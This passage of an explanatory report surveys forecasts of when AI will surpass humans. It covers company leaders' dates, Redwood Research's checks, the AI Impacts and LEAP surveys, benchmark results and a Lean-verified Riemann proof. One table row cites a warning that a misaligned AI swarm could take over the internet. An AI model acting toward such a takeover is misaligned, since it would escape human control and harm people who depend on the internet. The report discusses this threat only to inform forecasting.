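| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI: smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields | As early as 2026, perhaps much later | Redwood Research |
| Amodei, January 2025 | "Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" | Most likely 2026–2027 | Amodei |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines | "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Redwood Research |
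| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI, same definition as in 2024 | 1–2 years, perhaps considerably longer | Amodei |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Better than most humans at most cognitive tasks | A small number of years | Speech in India |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI | Likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Amodei |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A misaligned swarm that could take over the internet | 6–12 months | Amodei |
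| Altman, 2025 | Surpasses human intelligence in every field | By 2030 | IT之家 |
| Altman, August 2026 | A system that Altman considers AGI | By the end of 2026 | Infobae |
| Altman, November 2026 | "Mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists | Already | Daily Sabah |
| Pachocki, late 2025 | Automated AI research | March 2028, as a goal | Redwood Research |

### The argument behind the dates

Amodei and Altman argue similarly that AI has long improved exponentially and is now so close to the best people that a little more progress would take it past them. Amodei writes in his June essay that AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. AI has also started to help build the next AI. Amodei calls this the main cause of the speed-up he saw in the summer of 2026, and Pachocki aims to automate the work entirely.

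Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI needs five more doublings of some ability to overtake the best humans, and the first takes six months. Without feedback, all five take 30 months. If each doubling helps AI researchers enough that the next takes 20% less time, all five take about 20 months. So people who accept the whole argument can still disagree about the date, because they disagree about how many doublings remain and how much AI will help with the research.

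Amodei concedes that the exponential trend is "not certain" to continue, though it has held for a decade. In Abu Dhabi, Altman described electricity as the biggest bottleneck for the whole sector, and *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (Gnana, 2026) also reports him calling energy the industry's biggest challenge.

### Testing Anthropic's date

To make Anthropic's prediction checkable, Redwood Research inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things with no or almost no human help: AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research at any given company in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction will have failed.

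Since July 2027 was a long wait, Redwood Research also worked out what should happen on the way. It started from the scenario in *AI 2027*, where AI of about this level appears in September 2027. It judged that the real world of October 2025 was some four months behind the story. Some 27 months of the scenario therefore had to fit into the 17 months to March 2027, so everything had to happen in about 60% of the time. The result was this timeline for work inside an AI company:

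| By | What AI has to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Succeed at most tasks that take an engineer a day; make research engineers 1.8 times as productive |
| June 2026 | Succeed at most two-week tasks; make engineers almost 3 times as productive |
| September 2026 | Succeed at most tasks that take many months; make engineers about 5 times as productive |
| December 2026 | Do all or virtually all research engineering |
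| February 2027 | Do all or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Meet the definition of powerful AI |

Redwood Research put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the timeline ran far ahead of the trends. METR had measured exponential growth in the length of software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, and the trend pointed to 16 hours at the end of 2026. Redwood Research guessed that AI manages only half that length, or eight hours, on real work inside an AI company. The timeline required AI to complete tasks many months long by September. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, roughly 60 times the eight-hour estimate.

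It also predicted delays after AI had mastered most engineering. METR compares AI with good engineers, but full automation requires AI to beat the best engineers at the hardest tasks. AI often takes more than a year to go from outperforming decent professionals to outperforming all of them. Some rarely used skills will probably be hard to teach to AI. Even after AI automates all engineering, powerful AI might still be one to four years away.

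Redwood Research thought that AI helping to build AI would have a big effect on the trend only late. It estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%, since progress depends on more than engineering. It was more sympathetic to doubts about the trend itself. AI could barely do this sort of software work 18 months earlier, so the record was short, and another year and a half of such progress might bring large gains.

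By early December 2026 the timeline looked too fast. According to McCandlish, METR had concluded in November that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In an essay that month, Amodei asked for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without people), which implies that it hadn't happened yet. AI could in principle still take over all research engineering by the end of December, but that would be a surprise.

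But Redwood Research's own forecast seems to have been too slow. It expected December 2026 to look like the timeline's March 2026, with engineers about 1.75 times as productive. It reasoned that this would have little effect on the overall pace, but METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. More chips and more staff may account for part of this, so the estimate doesn't measure how productive the engineers are. Whatever the cause, someone extrapolating a steady trend would not expect the pace to double in a year. Redwood Research had said in advance that if the timeline held up through June 2026, it would put the chance of powerful AI at 15% by early 2027, 25% by the middle of 2028 and 50% only by the start of 2031, so it would still have bet against Anthropic's date.

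In early 2025 Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months, and thought it might write essentially all of it within twelve. Redwood Research judged in late 2025 that the 90% prediction had not come true, although the details were complicated. In June 2026 Amodei claimed only that AI wrote "most of the code", and only at major AI companies. AI's share of code did grow, but more slowly than he had predicted. That share is also a poor measure of AI's usefulness. When AI was probably already writing the majority of the code that Anthropic kept, the company's employees estimated that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster.

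### The charge of commercial interest

All these men run or help run companies that gain when investors and governments believe that superhuman AI is near. Quartz reads Amodei's January 2026 essay as partly a "positioning statement". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions that the September essay could be read as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's public share offering, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word. The timing gives the suspicion some support, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic filed a draft for its offering in early June, around the time of the policy essay, and OpenAI was preparing an offering too. Amodei also gave several of his dates while arguing for policies such as export controls on chips or new AI laws, which look more urgent if the date is near.

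The usual answer to the suspicion that laboratory heads make these predictions to sell shares is that people who only wanted to do that wouldn't ask to slow down. Amodei asked for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman said, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports him saying that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. On 30 November he went further and called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the company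 calls a "real competitive cost".

This answer is good but incomplete. A slowdown that binds everyone hurts the leading companies least, because it also holds back the firms behind them. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies also risk little by asking for a slowdown as long as governments refuse, and Alberto notes that President Trump said no. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and drawing others into the race. Pausing training or letting outside evaluators into the building is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, because the company gives something up immediately.

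Amodei hopes the slowdown, if it happens, would delay models from reaching critical levels of capability by a year or two. Adding that delay to his range from June would put powerful AI between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Altman's limits would mostly affect development after that point, since they concern how far AI should be allowed to surpass people.

Neither sincerity nor self-interest determines whether a forecast is right, and commercial interest doesn't reliably predict what someone will say. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, would benefit from excitement about AI, yet he dismisses talk of the singularity as speculation. Lifland and colleagues have no AI models to sell, but they also expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so commercial interest can't be the only reason for such dates.

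## What surveys and forecasting panels predict

Researchers and professional forecasters who don't run AI companies mostly give later dates than Amodei and Altman do, sometimes by decades. The longest-running source is a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Four times since 2016, it has asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people. In the latest round, they gave 2042 as the date when machines will do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for every *occupation*. The dates are 56 years apart for what sound like nearly the same event, so before taking either at face value, it matters how AI Impacts gets a year from the answers.

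### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). AI Impacts expanded to six venues in 2023 and has kept the questions nearly identical throughout.

AI Impacts calls the every-task milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the every-occupation milestone full automation of labor. For both, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. It also told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as automatable even if nobody has automated it.

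Both milestones include physical work, so they are much closer to the all-humans stage than to the almost-all-humans stage. Unlike the all-humans stage, they add a cost condition and compare machines with "human workers" of unspecified ability.

| Fielded | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 100 years away (middle answer) |
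| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and most of the dates up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts originally published 2059 for the 2022 survey, then cleaned the data and changed some code, which moved the date by a year. The 2016 entry for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and is the median of the researchers' raw answers. The other dates come from a more complicated calculation, so the 2016 entry isn't strictly comparable with the ones below it.

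Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts sent the latest round of its survey to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The 2042 date is therefore what researchers thought at the end of 2024, before any of the progress that alarmed people in the summer and autumn of 2026.

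The survey's organisers think that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. These employees see the strongest models first, and they seem likely to expect HLMI sooner than academics do, though the survey can't show this. If they do, a more representative sample would give an earlier date. The make-up of the sample can affect the forecast. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

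### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts asks half the respondents how many years it will take until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve rises smoothly from zero today towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set how soon and how steeply it rises. They average everyone's curves year by year, and the published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

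In the 2023 survey, the format of the question doubled the time respondents expected until HLMI. A randomly chosen half were given fixed probabilities, and they put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. The other half were given fixed years, and they put it 34 years away, in 2057. Nobody knows which format produces more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally to get the headline date of 2047.

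*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data, varying the remaining steps. The gamma curve fit some individuals' answers poorly. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. One person gave a 90% probability within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. Still, replacing the gamma curve with a flexible curve that passes through every point barely changed the group's result.

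How the curves are combined matters much more. If three researchers give a milestone a 2%, 5% and 90% chance by 2060, the mean is 32%, which is far from all three forecasts, and the median is 5%. Answers about full automation follow a similar pattern. Among people asked about the next 50 years, the mean probability was about 25% and the median 10%. Adamczewski finds that forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty.

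| Milestone and method (2023 survey) | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His code gives 2110 for full automation, while Grace and colleagues give 2116. The mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a sizeable minority thinks full automation is centuries away or will never happen, and reaching 80% depends on enough of these people's curves rising. With a median, their answers stop mattering once a clear majority is confident.

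Adamczewski's preferred estimate is the bottom row, which puts the 50% date 26 years later than the one in the headlines. He pools the two milestones because they are so similar, and because he finds that people report the HLMI date far more widely than the full automation date. AI Impacts has contributed to this by leading with HLMI in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), where it admits to "biasedly not including" the answers on full automation. This affects what a lot of people believe, since the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

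He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean. He would prefer that nobody quote a single year. He summarizes the results by saying that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and likely (80%) to be feasible by 2103. This summary still leaves out most of the disagreement. A quarter of the researchers gave full automation less than a 1% chance of being feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

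### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the two milestones was more than 60 years in each of the first three surveys and 56 years in the fourth. There should be no such gap, because occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. If anything, full automation should come slightly earlier, because it doesn't require machines to do tasks that nobody does for a living.

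thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, and offer several guesses:

- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People answering about occupations may have allowed for wars or bans.
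- Before the question on full automation, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may push the final date back.
- People may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- People may answer about when employers will actually automate jobs, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

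The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated are evidence against the guess about physical work, which would have let 2042 stand for mental work and 2098 for everything. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Medical practitioners, management, and the arts and media completed the top five. Some medical work is physical, but building trades and repair work are not among the five.

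The guess about adoption has better support, because even specialists make this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the full-automation estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey told people to leave deployment out. A researcher clicking through a long questionnaire could misread the question in the same way.

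Most respondents probably don't base their answers on a worked-out view of when AI will outperform everybody. The answers on narrower tasks also suggest this. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Tasks that are ten years away have less room to move than milestones that are 40 or 140 years away, and the two surveys sampled different people, but the milestone dates still seem to have moved much more than the dates for the tasks that make them up.

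The surveys support rough claims better than precise dates. Researchers disagree enormously, their forecast dates have been getting nearer, and as a group they have never dismissed early arrival. In 2023, their average forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

### Surveys with a lower bar

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar population for *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. They asked 296 people who had presented at NeurIPS or ICML when machines would collectively be able to do almost all (over 90%) economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than HLMI because machines only have to beat the median person paid to do each task, and they can fail completely at nearly a tenth of tasks, whereas a single failure rules out HLMI.

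Zhang and colleagues' respondents put the 50% date for their milestone at 2060, almost the same date that AI Impacts' respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in both 2016 and 2022. Zhang's milestone is easier, so it should come sooner. The surveys differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but respondents seem to have answered a vaguer question about when AI will be as good as people, and to have paid little attention to the details of the definition.

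The most recent poll uses a less demanding definition, and its respondents gave far earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on 103 researchers whom the publication Cybernews questioned online from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years.

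A sample of 103 is small, and Cybernews accepted respondents whose preprints no other specialist had reviewed, so this poll isn't equivalent to a fifth AI Impacts survey. The easier definition and the two extra years of progress both make the forecast date earlier, and the poll can't show how much each contributed. 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must hold both views. That is a surprisingly large overlap, although the two views are compatible for somebody who expects a breakthrough soon.

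### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its members are AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events). Unlike AI Impacts, LEAP repeatedly surveys the same people, so a change in its results is more likely to mean that they changed their minds.

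In the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this meant a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform an employee at the 90th percentile of the profession, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Human performance in 2025 is the standard.
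- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In most professions the top performer is far better than one at the 90th percentile, so the two versions could have quite different dates. The panel probably had the longer version in mind, because it is part of the question's description and the footnote reads like a loose summary.

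On that reading, LEAP uses the same percentile as Level 3 of Google DeepMind's scale, one step below the level that best matches the almost-all-humans stage. But LEAP is stricter than Google DeepMind's scale in requiring success in *every* non-physical occupation, so a single profession where AI falls short could delay AGI by years. The 2025 standard makes LEAP's definition easier to meet, because the bar doesn't rise as professionals get better AI tools.

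Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that it would arrive before 2100, so these aren't the years by which they think AGI is 50% likely. Under the same assumption, the experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

Multiplying the conditional 50% by 80% gives the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050, which is roughly 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 points. These figures are approximate because they treat several group medians as if they were one person's opinion. LEAP's 2050 is a conditional date and AI Impacts' 2042 is not, so the real gap between the two forecasts is wider than eight years.

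The other complication is that LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists, rather than when a system passes a test. A panelist therefore has to predict both what the system will be able to do and how a few hundred colleagues will judge it. Experts could easily take years to agree about every non-physical occupation, especially the ones few of them know anything about. They could also agree too early, if an impressive system leads them to overlook details of the definition. Researchers disagreed widely in the October poll, with a fifth saying that AGI was already here and most of the rest putting it in the future.

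### Forecasting sites

Some forecasting sites avoid disagreement over what counts as AGI by naming specific tests. The best-known is Metaculus, a website where anybody can submit probabilities and be scored on their accuracy. Its main AGI question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, score about 90% on a broad collection of exam questions, and solve interview-level programming problems. A separate question on "weakly general" AI leaves out robotics and combines an easier conversation test with school-level mathematics, a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

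The two Metaculus questions are easier to settle than LEAP's, but their tests are only proxies for general ability. A system could pass all four parts of the main question and still be worse than most accountants at accounting. It could also do every desk job and still fail because it can't assemble the model car. The two questions therefore don't correspond to the two stages, even though one includes physical work and the other doesn't.

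Prediction markets also tend to give earlier dates than researchers do. The 2026 review of forecasting methods puts the markets' central estimates for AGI in the 2030s, alongside those of models based on computing power, and contrasts them with the 2023 survey's date of 2047. The difference comes partly from what each group means by AGI, and probably also from who takes part. People who choose to bet on AGI are likely to follow AI news closely, while AI Impacts writes to everybody who published a paper.

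### The record so far

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but the same groups have also made many short-range predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of these predictions with what happened. Todd writes about AI and is on the LEAP panel, so some of the forecasts are his own. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, because things they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

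| Question | Forecast | What happened, according to Todd |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030; most of the panel was lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; most of the panel was lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
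| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The biggest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these in September 2026. Formal validation could take years and the proof may fail, but AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

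Experts probably underestimated the growth of METR's time horizons too, but the evidence is less clear-cut than Todd makes it sound. He writes that most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and slightly below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

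Forecasters who expected fast progress made errors in both directions. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion. But the scenario's technical progress was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that actual progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

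There are good reasons not to correct the long-range forecasts by the size of the short-range misses. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take about five years to reach the high nineties, and they nearly got there in one. Correcting the LEAP experts' forecast by a similar factor would shrink the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 to about five, which would put AGI in 2031.

Some of the misses in the table probably share a cause. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and Todd says a big reason for his own errors, especially the early ones, was that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a benchmark score can go from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4%. Anyone who made both mistakes would have predicted too little progress in mathematics and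 programming at once. Forecasters can correct such mistakes. Todd says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

The long-range questions also depend on things that the short-range ones barely measure. FrontierMath problems have known answers that a computer can check, while LEAP's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, which includes plenty of work that nobody has turned into a test. Forecasters did well on a question closer to this one. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This shows that the experts haven't underestimated the pace of every change, but slow adoption could explain the result, so it doesn't show that they are right about capability.

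A good record over 18 months of rapid progress also doesn't prove that company leaders are better forecasters. Todd's scoring covers only those months, when anyone who always predicts rapid progress would look good. Some of the leaders' predictions were clearly wrong, such as Amodei's in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months.

The surveys' one piece of evidence about long-range forecasting skill is how their dates have moved. AI Impacts' date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round, by a total of 19 years over eight years. Forecasters who use all the information they have should move their dates earlier about as often as later, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that they keep reacting too little. Three revisions are a short run, and the sample changed between rounds. But LEAP, which mostly avoids the problem of a changing sample, shows the same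 tendency. Its panelists rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who by Todd's account had been furthest behind, moved about twice as far.

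## How current systems compare with people

Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. But a high score is evidence about either stage only if we know how people did on the same test and who those people were.

### Ordinary people

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and checked that at least two people had solved each one within two attempts. The often-quoted human score of 100% therefore describes the panel as a whole, while the average participant got about 60%. Google reported 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. That is well above the average participant's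 score, but we can't tell from this score whether the system beat 70% of participants or 99%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and the controls. People can solve all of the games, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but 100% is probably not the average person's score either. The best AI model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, received two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

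The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and manages how much of the earlier play remains available to it. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the foundation treats that as the figure for comparing Astra with other models. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long stretches of text. For comparing AI with people, the 99.9% seems at least as relevant, since employers will use whichever software works best. Both scores also depend on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so they aren't simply the share of games that Astra won.

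### Practising professionals

OpenAI's GDPval compares AI with people who do the work for a living. OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to supply real pieces of work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The AI receives the same request and files, and other professionals in the occupation compare the two results without knowing which is which. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI had reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2.

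By that measure, AI had matched or passed the typical professional by the end of 2025, although counting ties as successes slightly overstates its performance. The tasks also favor AI because each one comes with full instructions and ends with one delivery, so the AI doesn't have to find out what the client really wants or respond to requests for changes.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole projects instead. Its 240 projects are jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

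GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within weeks of each other, so AI progress between their releases can't explain the gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The gap probably comes from the type of work tested. A freelance project has many parts, and one bad part can make a client reject the whole project.

Agents' Last Exam, another test built on real jobs, reports that top agents passed 2.6% of its hardest tier, a similarly low number. The test was designed to check the popular forecast that agents will outperform people at almost all jobs by 2026–2027.

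However, low scores at a test's launch are weak evidence about AI in December 2026. People who design a new test usually look for tasks that current AI fails, and the ARC-AGI-3 record rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. These two tests do show that agents could match professionals on short assignments while still failing at nearly all longer ones.

### Top experts

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote its problems to be difficult even for specialists. The best AI scored about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. The problems come from many branches of mathematics, so probably no single mathematician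 could match that score.

The International Mathematical Olympiad compares AI systems with the world's best secondary-school students, rather than with experts. Several systems got the full 42 points at the July 2026 Olympiad, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). A year earlier, AI models had reached the gold-medal standard but failed on problem 6, which is usually the hardest.

The most striking result outside mathematics comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This has clearer practical relevance than a maths score, because persuading people is a large part of sales, politics and law. But the study measured only how well the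 AI made a case, and a barrister also has to decide which case to make.

The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, still beat every AI model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench in October 2025. The institute projected that AI would match them around November 2026 if past improvement continued.

### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of a certain function, meaning every input at which the function equals 0, is either a negative even integer or a complex number whose real part is 1/2. These zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

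Hardly anyone expected a proof this soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and superforecasters had put a 10% chance on another of these being solved, by AI or anyone else, by the end of 2026.

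Alpöge didn't publish a conventional paper. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on the basis of four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
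2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using Lean to check Claude's work isn't circular, because Lean's checker works nothing like Claude. A small core of the program applies fixed logical rules to each step, with no statistical guessing. Programmers have rewritten that core in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the checkers that the Lean and Mathlib communities used come with a formal proof that they can't accept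 a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

The proof's logic is therefore about as certain as mathematics gets, but mathematicians have not yet fully understood or accepted it. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* advises readers not to consider the solution confirmed yet. That is fair if "confirmed" means that mathematicians have studied and accepted the argument, but too cautious if it means that the argument is valid. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) describes a 265-page draft guide by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who says that a central part of the reasoning still exists only as code. Some of Alpöge's colleagues have cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least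 two years and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). The institute's president told the BBC that its rules date from "a pre-AI era", and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

AI and a professional mathematician produced the proof together, so it can't be counted as AI alone outperforming every human. Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of the subject. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The two contributions are hard to separate from the outside. In August, Anthropic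 had reported that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, although it found a new result about the zeros. Either the model improved a great deal in three months or Alpöge's direction mattered, and quite possibly both.

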